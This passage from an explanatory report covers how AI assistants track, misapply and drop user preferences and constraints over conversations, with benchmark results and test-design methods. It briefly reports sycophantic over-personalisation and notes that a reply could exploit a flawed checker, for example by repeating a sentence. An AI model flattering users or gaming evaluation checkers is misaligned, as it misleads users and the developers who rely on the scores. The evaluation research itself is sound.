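More recent models have a different weakness. They apply remembered preferences too readily. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents 1,227 pairs of situations. The request and the remembered preference are the same in both situations of a pair, but only one situation calls for the preference. In one example, the assistant remembers that a user only drinks pour-over coffee made from single-origin beans, and the user wants help choosing a drink at a market stall. If the user's wristband has enough credit, the assistant should suggest a pour-over. If the credit covers only the self-serve urn, it should suggest the house coffee.

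The researchers had eight models choose from four prepared replies and then write their own replies to the same requests. Four of them are shown here.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable replies in both | Used the preference in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
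| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The two tasks have different scoring rules, so the gap between choosing and writing is approximate. A fairer comparison uses only the pairs where a model chose correctly both times. When the models wrote their own replies to those pairs, they still used the preference in both situations 72–92% of the time, so they could evidently recognise a suitable answer without producing one.

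Some of the failures are debatable. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. The grader, another language model, marked this as wrong, but someone who really drinks nothing else might welcome the advice. The researchers also excluded replies that offered one choice for each possibility, although a user might find them helpful. The true failure rate is probably lower than the table suggests, but a somewhat lower rate would still be concerning.

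Better search through the stored notes wouldn't solve this problem. Both requests are about coffee, so a filter that kept only relevant memories would keep the coffee preference in both situations. A stricter instruction distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies. It raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of writing suitable replies in both situations from 17.9% to 26.8%. However, on the multiple-choice task it made seven of the eight models less likely to use the preference where it did apply.

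### What people think of the guesses

Researchers call the excessive use of personal information *over-personalisation*. According to *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the test set OP-Bench divides it into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For the dinner, an assistant might mention the user's marathon training, repeat this in every reply, and praise the choice of restaurant because it suits a runner. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved notes even when none was relevant, and that models internally weighted the notes more heavily than the question. This weighting, called attention, is only a rough guide to what shaped the reply.

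A more direct test is whether people prefer the personalised answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, one with notes about the person and one without. When researchers told the model to use the notes where relevant, people preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the other in 41.9%. When the instruction was to use the notes only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, people slightly preferred the personalised answer, by 43.3% to 40.6%. When the instruction was to work in personal context whenever possible, they preferred the answer written without notes, by 49.3% to 34.6%.

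The result also depended on the model. With the ordinary instruction, people preferred personalised answers from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.2 but disliked those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers chose questions where the notes made a large difference to the answer, so the figures don't measure how people feel about personalisation in everyday use, where the notes may change little. When ten of the people repeated their comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

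The study's most worrying result is that automated judges chose personalised answers more often than people did. Among the comparisons where people had a clear preference, they chose the personalised answer 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time, and Skywork, a model built to predict which answers people prefer, 81.1%. Developers often use such judges to train and test assistants, and those who relied on these two would reward more personalisation than the participants wanted.

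People seem fairly comfortable with an assistant drawing conclusions about them, with some strong exceptions. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that made inferences from 18 people's own ChatGPT histories and asked them to rate 215 of these inferences. Participants rated 77.2% as accurate and gave an average comfort score of 4 out of 5. They were more often curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

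Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort score of 1.74. Intrusive but unsurprising inferences averaged 3.17. Participants also saw little use in 23 of the 166 accurate inferences. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, didn't think it needed to remember anything about family.

An assistant could easily make some of these errors in a restaurant search. When one participant pasted in a job description, the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. It also treated another participant's single request as a habit, and she wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time."

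The participants were regular ChatGPT users who had agreed to look at such inferences, so other people may be less comfortable with them. Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the information, averaging 3.75 for the company running the assistant, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. For example, a user might be happy for an assistant to infer that a guest uses a wheelchair and list accessible restaurants first, but not for it to share that inference with a booking service.

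### What developers publish about unstated wishes

Developers want their models to look beyond the literal request. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover the situation. They must also remain faithful to human intent and oversight, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of what someone wants. On that reading, a remembered preference for quiet places can help rank restaurants but shouldn't override a request for somewhere lively.

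According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also adds a subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. But general guidance like this leaves hard cases open. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which don't teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult. Two requests for a quiet restaurant last month would be a difficult case, since they could reflect a lasting preference or one guest's needs.

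Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. Anthropic gives the document a crucial role in training, so it is one source of Claude's defaults, even for users who have never read it.

### When a guess becomes a constraint

Users expect an assistant to infer obvious requirements, such as that a restaurant should be open, and good guesses save them a lot of typing. But the assistant can start to treat an unstated guess as a constraint that the user never set.

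Suppose that at turn 2 of the dinner conversation the user mentions the vegetarian guest, and the assistant lists three health-food restaurants without explaining why. The user doesn't object, because the places look fine and the list doesn't show what it leaves out. At turn 3 the user says "Make it Saturday", and the assistant looks for more health-food restaurants. The conversation now contains two lists of health-food restaurants and no complaint, which could easily be mistaken for approval. Models in the *Lost in Conversation* experiments also tended to stick with early wrong assumptions.

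If the assistant then saves "prefers health food" to its notes, the guess will remain there after the dinner. Lu and colleagues' PairPref results suggest that a model would keep applying it where it doesn't belong. The user would also have trouble removing it. Users can say "forget the budget" because they remember setting one, but they are unlikely to think of withdrawing a requirement they never made.

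An assistant can reduce this risk by recording where each entry came from and giving its own guesses less weight than the user's words. It can treat silence as neither approval nor rejection, much as Lu, Zeng and colleagues counted a coding agent's proposal as a requirement only after the developer explicitly approved it. It can also wait for a pattern before saving a habit, since a user who asks for a quiet table once may not want one at the next dinner.

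Most importantly, the assistant should use an unstated preference to order the options, not to exclude any. If it wrongly puts quiet restaurants first, the user can still scroll down to the lively ones, but if it removes the lively ones, the user can't tell that a guess shortened the list. Some guesses have to exclude options, as when the assistant assumes dinner is at seven and leaves out restaurants that are full then. The assistant should state such a guess briefly in its reply ("I've assumed seven o'clock") so the user can correct it, or ask the user first if a wrong guess would do enough harm to justify the question.

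## How to test whether an assistant kept up

To judge whether an assistant has kept up with a conversation, a tester has to know which constraints applied at each turn. Testers can seldom work this out from logs of real conversations, because users' messages are often ambiguous and people rarely say which replies they would have accepted. Researchers therefore usually build conversations in which they already know the constraints, using a script or a user simulator in place of a real user. The table shows four ways of doing this, with a restaurant search as the example.

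| Construction | Restaurant version | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Split a complete request | The day, party size, diet and budget arrive in separate messages | Whether the assistant can combine details that arrive late |
| Write backward from the last request | The last message settles on Saturday, and an invented earlier one asks for Friday | Whether the final answer uses the newest values |
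| Script the edits | The user asks for map links and later drops them | Which constraints each reply follows, including ended ones |
| Branch one conversation | The user suggests outdoor seating, then accepts the idea in one copy and rejects it in another | Whether the assistant acts on the user's decision |

### Splitting a complete request

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called *sharding*, which splits a task with a known answer into small pieces. One task asks how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. The first shard gives only the goal, which is to find out when he will be ready for a snowball fight. The other four add who he is fighting, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

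A user simulator reveals at most one shard per turn, reworded to fit the conversation. The assistant gets no warning that details are missing. On tasks with a single right answer, a checker scores each full answer the assistant attempts, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or no shards are left.

An assistant may fail because the task is too hard for it, so Laban and colleagues also gave it the original task in a single message. They then put all the shards into one message as a bulleted list. If a model does well on this list but badly in the conversation, the rewording doesn't explain the failure. A third version shuffled every shard after the first, to check that the details made sense in any order. They kept a task only if models scored at least 80% as well on both lists as on the original, averaged over ten runs of each. In the main experiment, scores on the unshuffled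 list averaged 95.1% of those on the original, so rewording explains little of the much larger drop in conversation.

That drop could still come from the conversation's greater length, the presence of the assistant's own early replies, or the assistant committing to an answer before it knew enough. Sharding measures the combined effect of these causes. The comparison also slightly favors the assistant in conversation, because it can attempt an answer at several turns but only once in response to a single message.

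A good test also needs tasks in which one new detail can change the whole answer. Translation is less suitable because a model can translate each piece separately. When Laban and colleagues revealed a document two sentences at a time, two models translated it about as well as when they saw all of it at once. The restaurant search is more suitable because a late remark about a vegetarian guest could rule out every place on the list.

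Sharding can't reveal relapse, because no shard ever cancels another. An assistant that obeyed everything the user had ever said would get full marks.

### Writing backward from the last request

Testing revisions takes more work, because a new date or budget usually requires a new correct answer. Tack and colleagues avoid this by keeping an existing task as the user's final request and inventing what came before it. A language model extracts the task and its details, then makes up earlier values for some of those details and related tasks the user might have done first. If the original task is to find a table for six on Saturday, the user in the invented history might first ask for Friday, or look for somewhere to meet before dinner. By the last message, every detail has its original value, so the original checker can score the final answer.

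A scheduler then spreads the changes over the conversation. The first message must contain a task and at least one detail. No message can give the same detail two values, each invented value must come before the real one that replaces it, and the user must finish describing one task before switching to another. The main test has two late details, two revisions and two switches, and lasts up to seven turns. Researchers can vary the number of each kind of change separately to see which hurts the assistant's performance most.

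The newest value is always the right one in these conversations, so an assistant could pass by always using it, even though that rule fails on rejected proposals and one-time exceptions. The checker also scores only the final answer, so it misses any earlier turn where the assistant went back to an old value, and a wrong final answer alone doesn't show which old value caused it.

By default, the user's messages are fixed in advance and begin with clear signals such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". If the assistant asks a question, the next scripted message is sent anyway. Tack and colleagues also offer a version in which a language model words each message based on the assistant's last reply.

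A test can measure something other than tracking. On the coding tasks, each turn had a limit of 100 tool calls, such as searching a file or running a program. GPT 5.1 solved 72% of the tasks from a single message and none in conversation, but it had often used up its calls or run out of time. Two other models had a limit of 200 because they reached 100 more readily. GPT 5.1's score of zero is therefore weak evidence that it didn't know what the user wanted.

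### Scripting the edits

Varshney and Yadav have a program choose every edit. At each turn, the simulated user can add, amend or withdraw a constraint, ask about something unrelated, or return to the task. Because the program chose the edits, it can work out the active constraints and the tombstones after every turn, so nobody has to label the conversation.

Each conversation lasts four to eight turns and has at most three active constraints at a time, which never contradict one another. At least one constraint changes or ends during each conversation, and half the conversations include a digression. The constraints, such as an 80-word limit, a reply all in capitals or a fixed closing phrase, are simple enough for code to check.

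Because every reply gets a score, a tester can see when the assistant dropped a constraint and whether it kept following one the user had withdrawn. An assistant that kept following a withdrawn constraint may have misunderstood the withdrawal, or understood it but followed the constraint anyway. To tell these apart, Varshney and Yadav have some models write out the current constraints before replying, and compare these with the correct ones.

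A script also needs turns that should leave every earlier constraint unchanged. Otherwise an assistant could score well by discarding old constraints whenever a new message arrives. In the 30-turn conversations that Yang generates to train StateIF, about 40% of the user's messages are meant not to conflict with anything said earlier.

Scripted edits are usually clearer than real ones. Varshney and Yadav wrote new phrasings and tasks for one of their three test sets, but even there the edits come from a short list of templates, and nearly all the constraints are about the form of the reply. A model that handles "drop the bullet points" could still miss a change that the user only implies.

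### Branching on the user's decision

Chen and colleagues test how a rejected suggestion affects an answer. In their example about buying four bags for $300, the conversation continues in one of four ways after the user gives the number of bags.

| Branch | What the user adds | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | $300 |
| Neutral | Two questions about the number of bags | $300 |
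| Retained | Suggests two bags, then rejects the idea | $300 |
| Revised | Suggests two bags, then accepts the idea | $150 |

In every branch, the user then supplies the weight and the price. Comparing Neutral with Original shows the effect of adding two messages that change nothing. Retained has the same number of extra messages as Neutral and the same correct answer, so any further drop in Retained must come from the rejected suggestion. Retained and Revised differ only in the user's decision.

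The revised task could also be harder than the original, so the researchers state it directly in one message and compare the scores for the two. Two more single-message versions include the suggestion and the decision, to test whether a change of mind confuses the model even without a conversation. With four branches and four single messages for each of 414 tasks, a model gives 3,312 answers.

The researchers also made sure a checker could distinguish the two versions. They discarded a change to a database query if the old and new queries returned the same result. In the programming tasks, the suggestion renames a function, and a program that defines both the old and new names fails, so an assistant can't pass by covering both possibilities.

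The branches aren't perfectly matched. Each conversation starts afresh, so the assistant's replies before the split can differ by chance, and a single pair of answers proves little. The neutral questions also mention neither number of bags, so the rejected suggestion may make the answer worse simply by introducing a second number. A further branch could test this by mentioning two bags in a harmless remark, such as that a neighbour had bought two.

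### Scoring one reply

Suppose that at turn 6 of the dinner conversation, the assistant lists three restaurants with tables for six on Saturday, nearest first. One is a steakhouse with nothing for the vegetarian, and the list still has map links.

| Constraint | Status at turn 6 | Does the reply follow it? | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three restaurants | active | yes | persistence |
| Table for six | active | yes | persistence |
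| Saturday | active | yes | persistence |
| Vegetarian meal | active | no | persistence |
| Sorted by distance | active | yes | persistence |
| Friday | superseded | no | relapse |
| Map links | withdrawn | yes | relapse |
| Up to $40 each | withdrawn | perhaps by chance | neither |
| Sorted by price | suspended | perhaps by chance | neither |

*Persistence* is the share of active constraints that the reply satisfies. Here it is 4 out of 5, or 0.8.

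The *relapse rate* is the share of ended constraints that the reply still follows. A suspended constraint counts as ended for that turn. Varshney and Yadav leave out any kind of constraint that replies satisfy more than 10% of the time when nobody has asked for it. Three restaurants with different prices can appear in six orders, so a list sorted by something unrelated will be in price order about one time in six. If 60% of suitable restaurants cost under $40, three chosen without regard to price will all be under $40 about 22% of the time. Both rates are above 10%, so the price order and the $40 limit are left out. That leaves Friday, which the reply did not follow, and the map links, which it still included, for a relapse rate of 1 out of 2, or 0.5. This assumes that the assistant rarely adds map links unasked; otherwise, they would be left out too.

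*Conversation success* requires every reply to satisfy all the active constraints. Like joint goal accuracy, it is very strict. An assistant that meets each of three constraints 95% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 40% chance of completing six turns without a violation. An assistant can therefore have a low success rate even when its persistence is high.

Yang combines the two kinds of error in a single score:

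score = persistence − 0.2 × relapse rate

If Yang's filters keep the same two ended constraints, the turn 6 reply scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, below the 0.95 that a reply must exceed to pass. Yang uses the score to choose the best of five replies for training. The penalty is small so that a reply that gets little right can't outscore a much better one just by avoiding ended constraints.

The score works less well for comparing conversations of different lengths. If the reply had also satisfied the vegetarian, the leftover map links would lower its score to 0.9 and it would still fail. In a longer conversation with ten ended constraints, the same mistake would lower the score by only 0.02 and the reply would pass, although it would bother the user just as much. A test should therefore report persistence and relapse separately.

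### Telling relapse from coincidence

A reply can satisfy an ended constraint even if the assistant hasn't remembered it. Varshney and Yadav estimate how often this happens by giving the model the same tasks without any constraints. The rate was below 5% for nearly every kind of constraint. The exception was a ban on a particular word, which replies met 94–95% of the time because they seldom used the word. The 10% limit on this rate excludes that ban from the relapse rate. For a constraint just under the limit, an assistant with no memory of it would still appear to relapse in almost one reply in ten.

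Yang treats constraints that forbid something differently. After a user withdraws a ban on the first person, a reply without "I" could mean that the assistant is still following the ban or that the reply didn't need the word. Yang therefore uses a language model to sort constraints by whether they require something visible in the reply, and counts only those that do towards relapse. Of the constraints that had ended, 37.8% were purely negative. Searching for words like "not" would have removed too many constraints, because 60.2% of those containing a negative also required something visible (for example, "don't write paragraphs, use a table").

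Measuring the chance rate seems the better method where practical. After a user lifts a ban on commas, a reply without any is good evidence that the assistant is still avoiding them, because most replies of any real length contain commas. Varshney and Yadav could count such cases, and found that relapse was concentrated in constraints of this sort, including bans on commas and digits. Yang's filter would have excluded both bans.

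A reply can satisfy both the old and new versions of a constraint. If the user tightens a limit from 100 words to 80, every reply that obeys the new limit also obeys the old one, so Varshney and Yadav don't count such a reply as a relapse. Yang doesn't count a relapse if the reply fully satisfies both versions, a rule that also covers loosened limits. If the limit rises from 500 words to 800, a 400-word reply meets both. But the assistant may have kept the reply short because it was still following the 500-word limit, and under Yang's rule that wouldn't count as a relapse either.

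These filters prevent testers from wrongly reporting relapses, but they also remove real relapses that users are unlikely to notice, such as continued use of a withdrawn price cap. A tester could detect these by running the conversation many times and leaving out any mention of a $40 cap in half the runs. If 22% of lists stayed under $40 when the user had never mentioned the cap and 60% did after the user had withdrawn it, the old cap would be affecting the answers, although no single list could prove it.

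### Code and model judges

A checker can be ordinary code or another language model. Code can count the restaurants or look for map links, and it returns the same result every time. It could also check for a vegetarian meal if it had the menus. Deciding whether a restaurant feels relaxed requires judgement, so a tester would normally use a language model. Varshney and Yadav use only code, which makes their scores easy to reproduce but limits the constraints they can test. Yang uses code for format, length, keywords and language, and a model judge for style, tone and content. The judge scores how fully a reply satisfies each constraint as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

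A judge's mistakes add up when a conversation has many ended constraints. Yang found that most of the judge's errors were at scores of 0.25 and 0.5. Before Yang set a threshold, these errors alone caused 77.8% of turns with 18 ended constraints to be rejected. Counting a relapse only at 0.75 or above reduced that figure to zero. Even a false-alarm rate of 8% per constraint would reject about 78% of turns with 18, if one false alarm were enough to reject a turn and the errors were independent. But the threshold can also miss real relapses, since a reply that kept one of three map links might score 0.5 and count as clean.

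A judge that checks each constraint separately can approve a bad reply. Yang notes that a response repeating the same sentence ten times could satisfy every constraint, and filters out repetition separately. Yang also uses different checkers for training and evaluation, so that a model can't get a high test score by exploiting a flaw in the training checker.

### Running the same conversation again

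Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same assistant may handle a request well one time and badly the next. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. For each request, they defined *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of the scores and *unreliability* as the 90th percentile minus the 10th, then averaged each measure over all requests.

Take two assistants that each attempt ten requests ten times, with 100 for a success and 0 for a failure.

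| | Successes out of ten runs | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | Ten on six requests, none on four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Assistant B | Six on three requests, seven on six, none on one | 60 | 90 | 90 |

Assistant A gets the same result every time on a given request, so its unreliability is 0. Its aptitude is 100 on six requests and 0 on the other four, for an average of 60. On nine of its ten requests, Assistant B's 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th percentile score is 0, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. Both are 0 on the tenth request, so both average 90.

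A user who gets a bad answer from B can start again with a reasonable hope of success, but only if they recognise that the answer is bad. A user of A would be wasting their time by starting again.

The percentiles are crude when each run either passes or fails. With ten runs, an assistant that succeeds twice on a request scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability, the same as one that succeeds eight times. A tester should always report the average score alongside the percentiles.

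Tests need repeated runs even with the randomness turned off. When Laban and colleagues set it to zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, unreliability in sharded conversations was still about 30, because one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation. Varshney and Yadav saw the same model's results shift by a few points between runs even when it always chose the most likely next word, so they compared systems only within the same run. They also treated each conversation as one observation when estimating uncertainty, since an error at turn 3 makes one at turn 4 more likely.

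### Whether simulated users behave like people

Simulators generally deliver the information they are supposed to, though it is harder to make them behave as people do. Laban and colleagues inspected 200 sharded conversations by hand and found that simulation errors invalidated about 2%. Chen and colleagues, who adapted the same simulator, found that 98.6% of the messages meant to carry part of a task conveyed it properly.

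*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on tau-bench, a test in which an assistant handles customer-service requests for an airline and an online shop. The people and the simulators worked with the same assistant on the same 165 tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

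The simulators were easier to help than real people. They gave more of the details at once, stayed polite and seldom complained. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. The assistant succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people or simulate users than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following their role, so a lower success rate doesn't show that a simulator is realistic either.

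To summarise the differences, the researchers score each aspect of behaviour by dividing twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two, then multiplying by 100. For GPT-4o's politeness, that gives 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) × 100, or about 48. Their overall index averages six parts:

- communication style
- the way users release information
- clarification
- reactions to problems
- the match in the assistant's success rate across easier and harder tasks
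- the ratings users give afterwards

Comparing groups of people with one another gives 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0.

Better instructions may not close the gap. In a small trial of 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its behavior became more realistic, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The study also exposed a problem with tau-bench's checker, which looks at whether the database ends up in the expected state. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. They may have missed some errors, since a customer can't see the database, but the checker can also reject a valid alternative solution. A test should therefore report both whether the conversation passed the check and whether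 the user was satisfied.

Comparisons with real chat logs show similar differences. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduced *realsim*, which compares simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones on eight dimensions, including what users want at each turn, their feedback, emotions, what they reveal about themselves and how much they write. The conversations cover 16 domains, from travel planning to song writing. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while six simulators made by prompting general-purpose models wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulators also gave much more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves. Giving them a detailed persona suited to the task made their personal disclosures even less realistic.

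A seventh simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages and came closer to them on most measures, although it wrote too little, at 90 words. Its training data overlaps with the test, so its results may be inflated. Liu and colleagues caution that the real conversations they used may not represent how people use chatbots now.

Even a user simulator that sounds realistic may not cover the range of things people do. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) grouped conversations by how the user behaved and scored how much the mix of groups differed between sets of users, with 0 meaning an identical mix. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model, differed from real users by 0.246 and 0.466. A combination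 of two simulators with different habits came closer to real users than either did alone.

### Customers who never leave

The people in the tau-bench study were also playing roles, with goals the researchers had given them. Real customers can lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment.

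At up to three points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator the real history and had it write the customer's next message. A language model then labelled the real and simulated messages in the same way. Both messages followed the same history, so differences between them couldn't come from the conversations having diverged earlier.

The simulator gave customers who eventually paid almost the right level of interest, but it made those who didn't pay much too interested. It cut the share of messages that resisted the sale from 25.1% to 13.5%, and raised the share that weighed up a purchase from 21.9% to 40.1%. Telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or unresponsive cut its average error to a fifth of what it had been. But the gap between its errors for buyers and non-buyers hardly narrowed, because it now made buyers too reluctant.

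These results come from a single sales service, where users have more reason to resist the assistant than someone looking for a restaurant does. Still, a person who has to say "no map links" a third time may well close the chat and search elsewhere. A simulator that continues to the last scripted turn gives the assistant a chance to recover that a real user might not.

### What an unrealistic user leaves intact

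A clear error still counts when the user sounds artificial. If a simulated user writes "drop the map links" and the next list has map links, the assistant has gone back to its earlier behavior. Testers can therefore use scripts and simulators to show that a failure occurs, and repeated runs to measure how often it occurs in those conversations.

Comparisons between matched conversations are also fairly safe if the simulator's faults affect both sides equally. In Chen's results, however, the simulator distorted non-buyers far more than buyers, so the effects may be unequal. The branching test by Chen and colleagues limits this risk by fixing the wording of the suggestion and the decision, so the simulator has little influence on the messages that differ between branches.

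The tests are much less useful for estimating how often assistants fail in everyday use, and it isn't clear whether they overstate or understate the problem. Cooperative customers made the assistant in tau-bench look too good. Laban and colleagues think their tests also understate the problem, because every simulated conversation stays on topic and ends with all the necessary information. But their tests may also overstate it, because few people reveal a request one small detail at a time. In a smaller experiment with two models, they found that performance dropped even when they split the request into only two parts, so the number of pieces probably isn't the main cause.

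Conclusions about clarifying questions depend most heavily on how the simulated user behaves. If it answers everything and never leaves, asking questions seems to have almost no downside. An assistant could ask ten questions about the dinner, get clear answers and produce an excellent list, but a real organiser would have given up before seeing it. Only tests with people can show how many questions they will tolerate.

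To choose between assistants, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing them broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easier and harder tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. In a test of changing constraints, those people should also be free to change their minds for their own reasons, because people following a script will announce each change as clearly as the script does. With unscripted changes, the tester would not know the correct constraints in advance, but could ask participants to note their current requirements privately after each message, much as Jin and colleagues had people record their thoughts while they chatted.

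## Why stated constraints get dropped

Assistants sometimes break constraints that the user stated clearly and never changed. The best-known evidence comes from sharding experiments by Laban and colleagues, in which a simulated user reveals a complete request one piece at a time. Their paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

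### A 39% drop

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six tasks. Every model scored lower on every task when the details arrived gradually than when they came in one message. The average loss was 39% of the single-message score, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was typical.

| Task | Original request | Same details in one list | One detail per turn |
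|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Call software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solve a school maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Caption a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarise documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The models' scores fell much less in good runs than on average. Aptitude, the score in a good run, fell by 16%, while unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs of the same request, rose by 112%. Models could often do the task in conversation, but this gap averaged about 50 points, so a user couldn't count on them to do it.

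With a single message, the highest-scoring models were also the most consistent, but in conversation they were about as unreliable as the others. Two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the rest.

### Four habits that go with failure

Laban and colleagues attribute dropped constraints to four behaviors that reinforce one another. Models write long replies and offer a full answer too early. To give that early answer, they fill gaps in the request with assumptions, some of them wrong. They then build on the answer even when later messages contradict it. For example, an assistant asked only for "somewhere nice for dinner" might list three steakhouses. When the user later mentions a vegetarian guest, it might keep the steakhouses and add a note about their salads.

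The evidence on early answers comes from the programming and maths tasks. On the other four, models nearly always answered at the first turn.

| When the first full answer came | Average final score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

The difference is large, but the comparison doesn't hold the task fixed. Some problems may make it obvious that a number is missing, which would delay the answer, and those problems may also be easier.

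The evidence on long replies is better controlled because it compares runs of the same request by the same model. The fifth of runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. In programming, the scores were 55.3 and 42.5. The only exception was calling software functions, where the shortest replies did worst. But long replies may partly be a result of failure, since a conversation that has gone wrong continues for more turns and its answers tend to get longer.

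Laban and colleagues found that final answers in conversation were 20–300% longer than answers to a single message. Even the correct programs were 27% longer. They take this as a sign that models patch their old answers and leave earlier assumptions in place, though they didn't count those assumptions directly.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of earlier replies more directly. They took finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. The user's messages stayed the same. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, this raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. If earlier replies caused most of the drop, removing them should have helped much more. However, the average includes conversations that had already succeeded, where the change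 could only lower the score.

In a smaller set of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069. When the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of each original reply, the gain was 0.068, so the harm doesn't seem to come from the length of earlier replies.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had scored lower than the single-message version. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement raised the score, though most replacements had no effect. With about six attempts per conversation, some would have worked by luck. To check this, the researchers reran conversations without edits on one model, Qwen3-14B, and found that editing gave a gain beyond that from rerunning alone. A bad early reply can evidently ruin a conversation, but bad replies don't account for the whole drop.

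### Constraints that only have to keep holding

Sharded tasks require a model to combine many details into one answer. A simpler test is to state a constraint once and check whether later replies still follow it. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEQUOR*, using 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. They extracted 1,446 constraints from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and left out those that models usually follow without being asked. Simulated people with different jobs and interests then asked a series of everyday questions. A reply counted as correct only if it met every active constraint.

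The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first and last turns, on average across all 11 models and for the best one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| How the user gave the constraints | Average fall | Fall for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, then more, up to three | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

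The 63% fall is partly due to those conversations going from one constraint to three. An assistant that met each constraint 90% of the time, with independent errors, would meet all three only about 73% of the time. But models also did worse once all three constraints were active than when the user had given all three at the start, so adding constraints gradually seems to lower performance too.

When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. It then fell faster than it had the first time. Evidently, models can follow a constraint in a long conversation if they have just received it.

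In a separate check, the model that judged the replies rejected 11.5% of good ones, so the accuracy figures are probably too low. This should have less effect on how accuracy changes over time.

Jia and colleagues tested ten models with a simulated user who changes topics and constraints, and who leaves after three failed replies in a row. Conversations with GPT-5 (August 2025) lasted 19.3 turns on average, and the model met every constraint in 14.1 of them. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 11.4 fully correct turns, and Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest of the ten, averaged 3.9. GPT-5 met 88.6% of individual constraints, but it met every constraint in only 72.9% of turns.

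The models usually did not recover from a mistake on the next turn. After a failed turn, GPT-5 got the next one fully right 29.1% of the time, and no other model did better. The test's design lowers this figure, because every conversation ends with three failures in a row and so contains at least two failed recoveries, however good the assistant is.

### Forgotten, misapplied or outweighed

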